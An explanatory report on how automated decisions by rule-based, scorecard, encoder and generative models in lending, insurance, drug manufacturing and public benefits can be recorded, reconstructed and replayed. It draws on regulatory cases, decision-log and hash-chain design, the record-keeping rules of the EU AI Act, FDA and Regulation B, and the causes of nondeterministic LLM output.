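# Auditability and reproducibility of automated decisions in regulated sectors, and the case for deterministic models

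## Automated decisions in regulated sectors, and the kinds of model that make them

An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely determines, a decision about a person, a product or a transaction. Examples include a program that rejects loan applications and a camera system that removes cracked vials from a production line. Some systems apply a few dozen rules that an employee wrote years ago, and others run on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

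Governments disagree about how much of a decision software must make before the decision counts as automated. Canada's federal rules, in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, cover any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, that includes a program that only summarises a file for the officer who decides. It excludes a program that rejects applicants under 18 where a regulation sets that age, because applying a fixed age takes no judgment. California's privacy regulations are narrower and cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. As Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* explains, they exempt a decision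 if a human reviewer understands the output, weighs it with other information and has the authority to change the result. "Largely determines" falls somewhere between the two, since it includes recommendations that are officially only advice but that staff nearly always follow.

Banks, insurers, drug makers and benefits offices must explain their decisions, largely because the people affected cannot check those decisions and often cannot undo them. A loan applicant does not see the score that led to a refusal, and a patient cannot tell a sterile vial from a contaminated one. The law therefore lets examiners, the people affected, and courts hearing disputes years later ask for an explanation. A decision is auditable if an outsider can establish, from evidence the organisation kept, what was decided, which system decided it, on what input and why. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026)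 points out that a US consumer lender without adequate records of its automated actions is in breach even if nobody has broken into its systems.

### Four cases

In July 2025 Earnest Operations, a US student lender, agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. US lenders must tell a refused applicant the specific reasons for the refusal, and the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the settlement document, alleges that Earnest sometimes gave the wrong ones. Employees chose the reasons from a drop-down menu. At times the menu lacked variables that had lowered applicants' scores, such as the rank of the applicant's school, so employees picked another reason from the list. Earnest also used a model to generate reasons. When that model failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the underwriting model had declined the application, without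 any view into the underwriting model. Earnest denies the allegations.

The insurance case is still in court. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022, and UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days. The tool at issue, nH Predict, compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care that patient should need, according to a critic's account of the suit, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). The plaintiffs say UnitedHealth used the tool to deny care. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions, and no court has ruled on the point. But UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims, so the suit depends on whether the software advised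 or decided, which is much the same question that separates Canada's definition from California's. In March 2026 the federal court in Minnesota ordered the company to hand over documents on how the tool works and who oversaw it, some of them going back to January 2017 (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al v. UnitedHealth Group Inc*, 2026). According to National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer’s Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026), the same principles apply well beyond health insurance.

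In drug manufacture, automated decisions are usually about objects, such as whether to reject a vial. Batches of injectable drugs can exceed 500,000 vials or syringes, according to The Medicine Maker's *Enhancing Sterile Drug Quality with AI-Driven Inspection*. That is too many for people to inspect by eye, so cameras photograph each one and software accepts or rejects it. By some estimates, older software rejects up to 20% of good product because it mistakes glare for a crack or a bubble for a particle, Jorge Delgado of the drug maker Amgen said in BioProcess Online's *Amgen's Deep Learning Approach To Vial Inspection* (2025). Amgen has been exploring neural networks, which learn from example images, as a remedy. Manufacturers that install them will have to answer to inspectors for their use. *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA),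 concerns a small drug maker that used AI agents to write its product specifications and production records. The firm told investigators it did not know the law required it to validate its manufacturing process, because the agent's output had never mentioned it. The FDA held the firm responsible all the same. The letter concerned documents rather than vial sorting, but the FDA would presumably also hold a firm responsible for its inspection software.

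In the typical arrangement for public benefits, according to Canada's guide, software reviews applications and recommends approval or denial to an officer. The directive still applies to the system when an officer signs the decision. As the directive stood in 2024, a department using such a system above the lowest levels of impact had to give a refused applicant a meaningful explanation. If it bought the software from a company, it also had to hold every released version and keep the right to test them for an audit or a court case.

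### One letter and four kinds of model

Suppose a home insurer sorts every claim letter into "pay", "refer to an adjuster" (an employee who investigates claims) or "refuse". One policyholder writes that her kitchen pipe burst in February while she was away for nine days, and the water ruined the floor and two cabinets. She asks for $2,840 and encloses a plumber's invoice and four photographs. Near the end she adds that the joint under the sink had been "dripping a bit since before Christmas". Her policy covers a sudden escape of water but excludes damage from a slow leak, so that remark may decide the claim. The right answer is "refer", because a careful adjuster would want to look at the floor first.

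Four kinds of model could do the sorting:

```
Rules        typed fields --> list of if-then rules --> decision

Scorecard    typed fields --> points, added up --> cut-offs --> decision
or tree                       (or a path of yes/no questions)

Encoder      whole letter --> network --> one list of numbers
                          --> added layer --> three scores
                          --> cut-offs --> decision

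Generative   instructions --> network --> next token --+--> finished text
model        + letter           ^                      |    --> program finds
                                |                      |        the label
                                +-- joins the text ----+    --> decision
```

Hand-written rules work on fields, so somebody first has to enter the date, the cause and the amount. The program then checks the rules in order. It refuses the claim if the policy has lapsed or does not cover the cause, pays it if the amount is under $1,000, and otherwise refers it. It refers the claim in this letter because $2,840 is more than $1,000, which has nothing to do with the drip.

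A scorecard gives points to each field and adds them up. Five years without a claim might add 30 points and photographs 15, while an amount over $2,000 subtracts 20. The total of 25 falls between the cut-offs for payment (40) and refusal (0), so the letter again goes to an adjuster. People may set the points by judgment, as they did for Earnest's first refinancing model, or a statistical program may fit them to past cases. A decision tree instead follows a path of yes/no questions that a training program has chosen using past claims, and practical systems often combine hundreds of trees. The drip doesn't affect the result in any of these models unless somebody has created a field for it.

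An encoder model takes in the whole letter. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each a list of numbers, and passes these through layers of arithmetic that adjust every token's numbers in the light of the others. "Dripping" near "before Christmas" therefore ends up with different numbers from "dripping" near "when I got home". The network's output is one list, typically several hundred numbers long, that stands for the entire letter. A small added layer, which the insurer has trained on old letters with known outcomes, turns that list into three raw scores. Say they are 1.1 for "pay", 1.6 for "refer" and −0.5 for "refuse". A standard formula called softmax then converts each raw score *z* into a share of the total:

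share of outcome *i* = e^(*zᵢ*) / (e^(*z*_pay) + e^(*z*_refer) + e^(*z*_refuse))

This gives 0.35, 0.58 and 0.07, so "refer" has the highest score. A cautious insurer would add thresholds, for example paying only above 0.90, refusing only above 0.95 and referring everything else. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026), which describes a similar model with the outcomes yes, no and defer, recommends keeping such thresholds outside the network and recording them as policy, so that a reviewer can work out the routing rule from stored values. The encoder can produce only those three scores, so it cannot return a fourth outcome or a reason for its decision.

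A generative model gets the same letter inside a longer text, which includes an instruction to choose one of the three outcomes and may also include the wording of the policy. The network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats on the longer text until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the program picks; at zero it takes the most probable token. The result might read "Refer. The customer mentions a drip before Christmas, and the policy excludes slow leaks." Another program then has to find the decision in that text, and it needs some way to handle an answer like "Pay, subject to an adjuster's visit", which is none of the three outcomes.

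The generative model is attractive here because it needs no training on old letters, can take the exclusion clause as input, and produces something that looks like a reason. The insurer can also restrict its output to a single token and allow only the three labels, which makes it behave much more like the encoder. Some of the contrast between the two models therefore comes from how people use them.

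### Static, deterministic, explainable, accurate

A system can have any one of these four properties without the others, though discussions of regulated AI tend to conflate them. A model is *static* if its parameters, the numbers set during training, are frozen. It is *deterministic* if identical inputs always give identical outputs. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, the draft European rules on AI in medicine manufacturing, treats these as separate conditions and requires both for critical uses.

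Frozen parameters do not guarantee repeatable answers. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) tested fourteen commercial deployments at settings meant to remove randomness, and they did not reproduce their own assessments. Even where the label stayed the same, the evidence behind it often changed. A vendor can alter a hosted model without telling anyone, so these results could reflect changes to the models themselves. The better evidence comes from models that the researchers ran themselves from downloadable parameters. Whether these were reproducible depended on the software that served them, because of how computers group and round arithmetic. Conversely, a model whose parameters change regularly can give repeatable answers between changes. If an insurer refits its scorecard every night, the same letter gets the same answer all Tuesday,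 and perhaps a different one on Wednesday.

An encoder that picks the highest score is deterministic almost by construction. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026), on a system that chooses one of five interventions for a student, explains that a fixed network followed by "take the largest" is a function, so each input has one output. Determinism does not make the encoder *explainable*, which requires that somebody can give the true reasons for a particular output in terms a person can follow, and a few hundred numbers do not provide those reasons. The European draft therefore calls for feature attribution, a family of methods that divide a model's output among its inputs to show how much each contributed.

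Generative models pose a different problem because they readily produce explanations that may be false. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading systems built on language models, reports that on financial classification tasks, models' accounts of which inputs mattered did not match what drove their answers. A readable model does not guarantee accurate notices to customers either. People chose the variables and weights in Earnest's scorecard, yet some of the notices sent to applicants were allegedly wrong.

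Accuracy, unlike the other properties, depends on the cases as well as the model. Mahmood, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Tablets*, trained twelve image classifiers to sort photographs of tablets into normal and defective. The best scored 88.56% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed defects and false alarms. When the researchers tested the same trained networks on another collection of tablet photographs, the two of a type called vision transformers did worse, although their parameters had not changed. Repeatable models can also be inaccurate. The survey of trading systems reports small models that were almost perfectly repeatable but right only 20 to 42 percent of the time, while the most capable models gave the same answer to the same input in only 50 to 96 percent of cases.

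The starkest example involves no machine learning. Until June 2023, according to the Massachusetts settlement, Earnest automatically declined any applicant who did not have at least a green card. The rule was static, deterministic and explainable in one sentence, and it rejected applicants before anyone considered whether they could repay.

### Record, reconstruct, replay

Evidence about a past decision comes at three levels. A *record* shows that a decision took place, with the claim, the date and the outcome, "refer". *Reconstructing* the decision means establishing from records the input, model version, settings and human steps behind it. For the burst pipe claim, that means the letter as it arrived, the encoder version, the three scores, the cut-offs then in force and the name of anyone who changed the result. *Replaying* the decision means running the same version on the same letter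 and getting 0.35, 0.58 and 0.07 again.

Many systems only keep a record of their decisions. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* reports that, in one production deployment in regulated finance, none of the frameworks for building AI agents came with a per-decision record good enough to support the reasons a lender must give a refused applicant. Decisions are easiest to reconstruct in rule-based systems because, as *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) observes, they can be recomputed from the rules and the logged input alone. For these systems, reconstructing a decision is nearly the same as replaying it.

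An auditor may be able to trace a decision based on a generative model's output without being able to reproduce that output. *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (2026) reports that a result can be recalculated from the model's stored responses, but that calling the external model again is not expected to give the same wording. An insurer that kept the generated text about the dripping joint could thus show exactly how it led to "refer" and still be unable to make the model write that text again.

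Replaying a model does not always reconstruct the whole decision. The Massachusetts settlement alleges that, until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could override the model's recommendations and had no settled practice for recording when they did. Running the old model again would return an applicant's score but would not show whether anyone had followed it.

The cases above differ in which of the three levels they demand, and later sections examine this for each rule. The Massachusetts settlement obliges Earnest to keep the inputs, the model's prediction and how it used that prediction for every application, along with an inventory of each model's parameters and dates of use. These records allow reconstruction and include most of what a replay would need. Canada's directive, with its stored versions and right to test, comes closer to replay. The Minnesota court ordered UnitedHealth to produce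 documents on the design and purpose of nH Predict but let it withhold the data, rules and source code. The plaintiffs can therefore learn how the tool was supposed to work but cannot rerun it on Gene Lokken's file.

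## The records needed to reconstruct a decision

Suppose the policyholder with the burst pipe disputes the outcome three years later. By then the insurer has replaced its encoder twice, and the adjuster who visited her has left. Whoever handles the complaint can work only from what the software and the staff wrote down at the time. If the insurer used the encoder, an adequate record of her claim might look like this (the values are illustrative):

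```
Claim               HC-20418
Received            2026-03-03 09:14:07 UTC
Input as received   letter.pdf, 1 page               hash 7c1e...
                    invoice.pdf, 4 photographs       (not passed to model)
Preprocessing       text-extract 2.3; cuts at 512 tokens; letter had 438
Model               claims-encoder 4.1               hash b90a...
Label order         pay, refer, refuse               hash 02f6...
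Cut-offs            pay above 0.90; refuse above 0.95; otherwise refer
                    (in force since 2026-01-15)
Raw scores          1.1, 1.6, -0.5
Shares              0.3508, 0.5784, 0.0708
Label               refer
Scored              2026-03-03 09:14:09 UTC
Reason given        "An adjuster needs to inspect the damage."
                    (letter sent 2026-03-03)
Override            none
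Human steps         adjuster 311, 2026-03-12: inspected floor and
                    cabinets; old rot in one cabinet base;
                    paid $2,210 of $2,840
```

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash.

### Why each field is there

The insurer has to keep the letter itself, because a database holding only the date, cause and amount would omit the drip. It also has to know how the preprocessing program changed the letter before the model received it. Many encoders accept at most 512 tokens, and programs commonly cut off the rest. If this letter had been 600 tokens long, the cut would have removed the end, where the policyholder mentions the drip. Anyone who read the full letter three years later would then wrongly conclude that the model had received that passage and given the drip no weight.

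The model's name alone doesn't reliably identify it. An engineer might retrain the encoder and save it under the old name, and only the hash would show that the file had changed. The label order must be recorded too. The encoder outputs three numbers in a fixed order, and a separate file determines which outcome each number belongs to. If somebody reordered that file, 1.6 would become the score for "refuse".

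With the raw scores and the cut-offs, the complaints handler can redo the last steps on a calculator and arrive at "refer" again. A score does not explain an outcome without its cut-off, because a letter that scores 0.93 for "pay" leads to payment under a cut-off of 0.90 and to a referral under a cut-off of 0.95. Rounding can also obscure the outcome, because 0.9004 and 0.8996 both appear as 0.90 but only the first is above a cut-off of 0.90.

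The record gives the reason in the words the policyholder received. An investigator can find a mismatch like the one alleged at Earnest only if the firm kept both the notice and the variables that led to the refusal.

The record of a human step needs more than the reviewer's name. An entry reading "approved, adjuster 311" would not satisfy California's test of genuine human review, while the note about the rot at least shows that the adjuster looked at something besides the score. The record should also state when nobody overrode the model, because a blank could mean either that the reviewer agreed or that there was no reviewer.

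The recorded times show which policy wording, cut-offs and model were in force when the insurer made the decision, and whether it met its deadlines for replying.

These records are enough to reconstruct the decision. To replay it, the insurer must also keep the files that the hashes identify, because nobody can recover a file from its hash. It also needs to keep a computer that can run them.

### What a generative system adds

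More things feed into a generative model's answer, so the record has to be longer. If the insurer had sent the letter to a hosted model, one that runs on the vendor's computers, it would need most of the fields above and these as well:

```
Prompt              full text as sent, 3,912 tokens   hash 51d7...
Retrieved documents home policy wording, July 2025 edition, section 4(c)
                    adjusters' manual, 9th edition, page 31
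Sampling settings   temperature 0; seed 17; at most 200 tokens
Model requested     "vendor-model-latest"
Model reported      "vendor-model-2026-02-10"
Tool calls          policy_status(HC-20418) -> "active, premium paid"
Attempts            2 (first output contained no label; text kept)
Raw output          "Refer. The customer mentions a drip before
                    Christmas, and the policy excludes slow leaks."
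Label finder        version 1.4 -> "refer"
```

The prompt is everything the model received, including the insurer's standing instructions. An employee may edit those instructions often, and adding a sentence such as "when in doubt, refer" can change thousands of outcomes even if the model stays the same. Retrieved documents are passages that a search program finds and adds to the prompt. Their edition matters because an older policy wording might not exclude slow leaks. A tool call is a request by the model for another program to look something up or carry out an action. The insurer has to store the answer returned at the time, because a policy that was active in March may have lapsed by June. The seed, if the vendor offers one, is the number that starts the random number generator.

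The record of attempts is easy to leave out. Many programs ask the model again when its answer contains no usable label. An insurer that kept only the last answer could not show that it had asked twice, and a dishonest one could keep asking until it got a refusal.

The encoder's record has a hash of the model file, which the insurer computed itself. For the hosted generative model, the insurer has only the vendor's version label and cannot check that the label referred to the same parameters on two different days. Hosting causes this gap, so a hosted encoder would have it too. An insurer that ran a generative model from downloaded parameters could hash the file. The hosted generative model's record also has no counterpart to the three shares unless the vendor returns token probabilities.

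In practice, firms often store much less. According to Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, companies that connect their software to an AI service often log inputs and outputs but leave out the model version, prompt, retrieved documents, configuration, thresholds and later processing. Such a log would show the burst-pipe letter and the word "refer", but not whether the prompt included the exclusion for slow leaks.

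### How a hash chain reveals altered records

A complete record is little use if an employee can quietly edit it. A hash chain makes edits visible by giving each record a hash that depends on the record and on the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(recordᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

H is the hash function. Most systems use a standard one such as SHA-256, which turns an input of any length into 256 bits. The chain starts from an agreed value *h*₀.

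A toy version shows how it works. Let each record be just the amount of a claim, and let H add the amount to seven times the previous hash and keep the last three digits. Starting from zero, three claims give:

```
Claim    Amount    Calculation              Hash
1          640      640 + 7 x   0 =  640     640
2         2840     2840 + 7 x 640 = 7320     320
3          415      415 + 7 x 320 = 2655     655
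```

If somebody later changes the second amount from 2,840 to 2,480, recomputing the chain gives 960 for the second claim and 135 for the third, instead of the stored 320 and 655. The mismatch begins at the altered record, so an auditor can see where to look. The toy function is weak, though, because if the forger changes 2,840 to 840, the second hash is still 320 and the chain still matches. Nobody has published a way to find a substitute like this for SHA-256.

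An easier method for an employee with full access to the database is to edit a record and recompute every hash after it, which leaves the chain consistent. To prevent this, the insurer has to regularly deposit the latest hash with somebody it doesn't control, such as a timestamping service or its auditor. In 1991 the cryptographers Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linking timestamped documents in a hash chain, and Surety, the company that grew out of their work, printed a hash every week for years in the classified pages of the *New York Times*.

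If the insurer deposits *h*₃ on Tuesday and the chain still recomputes to *h*₃ three years later, this proves only that the three records existed in exactly that form by Tuesday. A false reason that an employee wrote on Monday would still have a valid hash. A decision that the software never logged leaves no break in the chain, so the auditor has to compare the number of records with an independent count, such as the number of letters that the post room scanned. Records written since the last deposit are unprotected, which is a reason to make deposits often.

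### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has the most direct rule on logs. The rule applies to high-risk systems, which include those used in hiring, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits, as well as AI in some products that EU safety law already covers. It probably would not apply to the insurer's claim sorter, because the Act's entry on insurance covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies.

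Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

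Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people at a distance by their face or other bodily features. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For a credit model, the Act requires only traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", without listing a score, a threshold or a model version. The Act therefore requires a record. It may also require reconstruction, depending on how courts and standards bodies interpret the traceability requirement, but none of the three articles requires a replay.

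None of these duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the AI Omnibus. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Under the new Article 113, the high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, and those sections contain all three logging articles.

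Under Article 111(2), the duties apply to a system that was on the market before they take effect only if its design later changes significantly, although public authorities face a separate deadline. A private lender that installs a model in November 2027 and leaves it unchanged could therefore, on the face of it, run it for years without keeping the logs the Act requires.

Standards are supposed to supply the detail missing from Article 12. ISO/IEC 24970, on logging in AI systems, sets out common logging capabilities, requirements and a model of the information a log should hold. It became a draft international standard in 2025, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been working on a counterpart under the same number. A company that follows a European standard will be presumed to comply with the matching duties once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official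 Journal. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) describes the postponement as giving the standards committee time to publish. Until it does, a firm buying a system has no settled list of fields to ask for.

Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations has set rules for US drug makers' electronic records since 1997. Other FDA rules determine which records a manufacturer must keep, and Part 11 governs how to keep them on a computer. Its central requirement is an audit trail, a secure, computer-generated log that records the time of every operator entry or action that creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not obscure the earlier information, and the firm must keep the trail at least as long as the record. For a batch of injectable drugs, that generally means at least a year past the expiry date.

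Part 11 thus requires firms to be able to reconstruct the history of a record. If a supervisor changes a batch's count of rejected vials from 4,100 to 410, the audit trail must show both numbers, the supervisor's name and the time of the change. The text refers to operators' actions, so it does not clearly require a log of why a neural network rejected a particular vial. Part 11 also requires firms to validate their systems for "consistent intended performance", which encourages repeatable software but does not require anyone to rerun a past decision. In 2003 guidance, the FDA said it would use discretion in enforcing several of these provisions, including the one on audit trails, but would still enforce the underlying record-keeping rules.

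In US consumer lending, Regulation B requires a lender to keep the application and any other recorded information it used to evaluate the applicant, along with the notice of its decision and the statement of reasons, for 25 months after that notice. The rule does not mention model versions or cut-offs, which are also needed to reconstruct a decision.

The official commentary on Regulation B makes two allowances for record keeping, and how much each one helps a lender depends on the model. A lender that enters items from an application into a computer and decides mechanically on those items alone may keep just the items. That means keeping a few fields for a scorecard, but the whole letter for a model that takes one as input. A lender also need not store a copy of a document, such as a refusal notice, if its system can promptly regenerate all the pertinent information. A program that fills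 in a template from stored codes can do this. A generative model that wrote the notice afresh might well word it differently the second time, for reasons covered in the next section, so the lender would have to store the text it sent.

Newer proposals pay more attention to the quality of electronic records. In 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed rules for transfer agents, the firms that maintain companies' lists of shareholders. According to Forvis Mazars' *U.S. Financial Services Regulatory Center Update Sept 9*, the firms would keep most required records for at least six years, with controls for their integrity and "reproducibility", and would have to explain a rejected item to whoever submitted it within one business day. Reproducibility here means that a firm can produce a faithful copy of what it stored, which is much easier than making a model repeat its answer.

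### What examiners may request

Examiners often want more than the written rules demand. On 16 September 2026 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the association of US state banking regulators, released a framework for assessing AI at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial firms, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the framework gives their examiners questions to ask, documents to request and risk tiers. Examiners can choose whether to use these materials. The framework also covers generative AI, which the federal guidance on model risk leaves out, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026).

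The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, followed in November with a framework aimed mainly at that gap (OCC, 2026). Jaeger (2026) covers it in *OCC gives examiners a six-pillar playbook for bank super intelligence use*. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for what it used to call artificial intelligence, so it includes ordinary chatbots. One of the framework's sixteen components is "Documentation & Auditability", which the OCC groups with testing, vendor risk and internal audit under the heading of assurance, meaning evidence that a bank's controls continue to work. Such evidence concerns many decisions over time, since even a perfect record of one refused loan may not show that the bank's reviewers catch errors.

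Insurance regulators can first use a questionnaire from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) to find out how much AI an insurer uses, then decide how closely to examine it. If the use is limited or carries little inherent risk, they may stop there. One part of the questionnaire relies on the insurer's own assessment of risk and materiality, so the insurer in the example might never have to produce its log if it rated its claim sorter as minor and the regulator accepted that rating.

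### Evidence in other hands

Firms often lack the evidence that all these rules assume they have. Piernot describes an AI-assisted decision as the product of a chain in which the company using the system, its software supplier, the cloud provider and the developer of the underlying model may each hold part of the evidence, and perhaps none of them is solely responsible for updates. The law still expects the company at the end of the chain to explain the result.

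The AI Act only partly closes this gap. Articles 19 and 26(6) cover only logs under a party's control, so a lender has no duty to keep logs that exist only on a vendor's servers. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with its suppliers on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. This helps the company that built the credit model, but a lender that licensed the model has to negotiate its own terms.

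Those terms need to cover the fields the lender cannot fill in by itself: the exact version behind each answer, notice before that version changes, and copies of the vendor's logs for as long as a borrower could bring a dispute. A right to inspect the logs is weaker than holding copies, because the vendor can delete its logs on schedule or go out of business. Canada's directive, as it stood in 2024, went further and had departments keep every released version of higher-impact software. That works for software a department can install, but a vendor is unlikely to hand over the parameters of its most valuable hosted model. It may also withdraw the model, which the section on version control covers.

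### Keeping records and deleting them

Disputes give firms a reason to keep everything, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets them keep data that identifies a person only for as long as its purpose requires. People can also ask firms to erase their data. There are exceptions for legal obligations and legal claims. The AI Act does not settle the matter, because its six-month minimum retention period applies only where data-protection law does not provide otherwise.

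Six months is a short time to keep logs that a lawsuit may require. The court order in the UnitedHealth case went back more than nine years. European courts follow different procedures, but a lender there that deleted its logs after six months would also have few records with which to answer a borrower who complained in the second year. A firm can defend a longer period if it ties it to something definite, such as the deadline for bringing a claim, which is a much stronger justification than "in case we need it".

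Erasure also conflicts with the hash chain. If the insurer puts the whole letter into the chain and later deletes it, nobody can recompute that link, and the gap looks the same whether the insurer obeyed the law or destroyed evidence. The usual remedy is to keep the letter outside the chain and put only its hash inside. A short text, such as a name, is easy to recover from its hash by hashing every likely name, so the program adds a long random number, called a salt, to the letter before hashing it and stores the salt beside the letter. On the deletion date the insurer destroys both the letter and the salt.

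The chain then still verifies from end to end. The claim number would also have to be deleted, because it leads back to the policyholder, as would the adjuster's notes on her cabinets. The remaining records show that claims-encoder 4.1 scored a letter at 0.5784 for "refer" on 3 March 2026, under cut-offs that anyone can check. Nobody could use those records to replay the decision or find out whether the letter had mentioned a drip.

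## Why the same input can give different outputs

An insurer that sends the burst-pipe letter to a generative model twice may get two different texts, even at temperature zero. Random draws are the best-known cause, but rounding in the computer's arithmetic, other customers' traffic and the programs that assemble the prompt can also change the output. Some of these also affect an encoder, but they seldom change its label.

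### Random draws

A generative model turns the raw scores *z* of all possible next tokens into probabilities with the same softmax formula as the encoder, but first divides each score by the temperature *T*:

probability of token *i* = e^(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*zⱼ*/*T*)

Suppose the insurer's instructions tell the model to begin with the label, and no other token has a real chance of coming first. With the same raw scores as before (1.1 for "pay", 1.6 for "refer", −0.5 for "refuse"), the probabilities are:

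| Temperature | Pay | Refer | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.92 | under 0.0001 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In a hundred runs on the same letter at temperature 1, the model would refer the claim about 58 times, pay it 35 times and refuse it seven times. Even at 0.2, it would pay about one time in 13. The formula is undefined at a temperature of zero, so at that setting programs skip the draw and take the most probable token.

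A fixed seed also removes the randomness, because it makes the random number generator produce the same numbers every time. But a fixed seed or a temperature of zero guarantees the same output only if the raw scores are the same each time, and on most servers they are not.

### Sums that depend on their order

Computers keep a limited number of significant digits and round off the rest, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. Take a toy computer that keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

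```
(1000 + 4) + 4     1004 rounds to 1000, then 1004 rounds to 1000
1000 + (4 + 4)     1008 rounds to 1010
```

The exact answer is 1,008. Real chips keep more digits, so their errors are much smaller, but a large model performs billions of additions for each token, and errors in each layer carry into the next.

A language model can give different outputs for the same input because its results can depend on the other requests the server receives, which no single customer controls. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the US AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, rejects the popular explanation that outputs vary because graphics chips split the work among thousands of cores and add up the results in whatever order the cores finish. The company multiplied the same two matrices on a graphics chip 1,000 times and got the same result, to the last bit, every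 time. The software sets the order of addition in advance, so a server that receives exactly the same set of requests will produce exactly the same outputs.

### Other people's traffic

Servers process many requests together in a batch, because graphics chips are much faster that way. The size of the batch affects how the software divides up each sum. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers. If the row is alone on the chip, the software splits it between two processors, which compute (*a* + *b*) and (*c* + *d*), and then adds the two results. If the batch holds four rows, there is enough work for both processors, so each row stays on one processor, which adds from left to right. On the toy computer, 1,000, 4, 4 and 4 add up to 1,010 with the split and 1,000 without it.

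The raw scores for a claim letter can therefore differ slightly between a quiet hour and a busy one. Servers also save their work on text they have already processed, such as the standing instructions at the top of each of the insurer's prompts. Whether a server reuses that work or repeats it changes how the additions are grouped.

*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much server load alone changes a model's output. It tested two models on 1,319 school maths problems at temperature zero, under three levels of load ranging from eight requests at a time to all of them at once. Load changed the text of a Qwen model's solutions to 790 problems (60%), but changed its final answers to only 33 (2.5%). For a Llama model, the text changed on 484 problems and the final answer on 16.

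An insurer that uses a hosted model cannot record this cause of variation, because it depends on what the vendor's other customers were sending at the same time. The scores from a hosted encoder on a shared server also vary with other customers' requests, though its label rarely changes.

### New machines and reordered documents

Replaying a decision years later usually means using a newer chip or newer software, and either can change the order in which numbers are added. Thinking Machines Lab notes that its matrix test gives the same value every time on one set-up but possibly a different value on another. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) compares outputs across hardware, software and numerical formats. It proposes storing each model parameter in 16 bits but doing all the arithmetic in 32, which makes the rounding errors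 smaller without eliminating them.

If the insurer reruns claims-encoder 4.1 on a new machine in 2029, it may likewise get a slightly different score, such as 0.5783 for "refer" instead of 0.5784. The insurer would do well to decide beforehand what counts as a successful replay, for example the same label and scores within 0.001. Otherwise a policyholder's lawyer may present a difference in the fourth decimal place as proof that the model has changed.

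Retrieval can change the prompt. If the exclusion for slow leaks and a page of the adjusters' manual match the letter equally well, the search program may return them in either order, so the same letter can produce different prompts. A fixed rule for breaking ties prevents this.

Ties are a small problem compared with models writing their own searches. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times each on 100 invented cases, half of them alerts about suspicious transactions and half errors in financial data. One case involved a security with a missing identifier. On the first run, Claude searched the history of earlier fixes and found nothing. On the other two, it worded the search slightly differently and found an entry covering 50 similar cases. All three runs ended in "escalate". On average across the cases, 94 to 95% of runs gave the most common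 decision, but only 45 to 52% followed the most common path when the comparison included what the models had searched for and found. The study used the vendors' default sampling settings, so random sampling probably explains some of this variation.

### How small differences grow in generated text

Let *p* be the chance that a token differs from the one in an earlier run. If the chance is the same for every token, a text of *L* tokens stays identical with probability (1 − *p*)^*L*, so

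probability that the text diverges = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*

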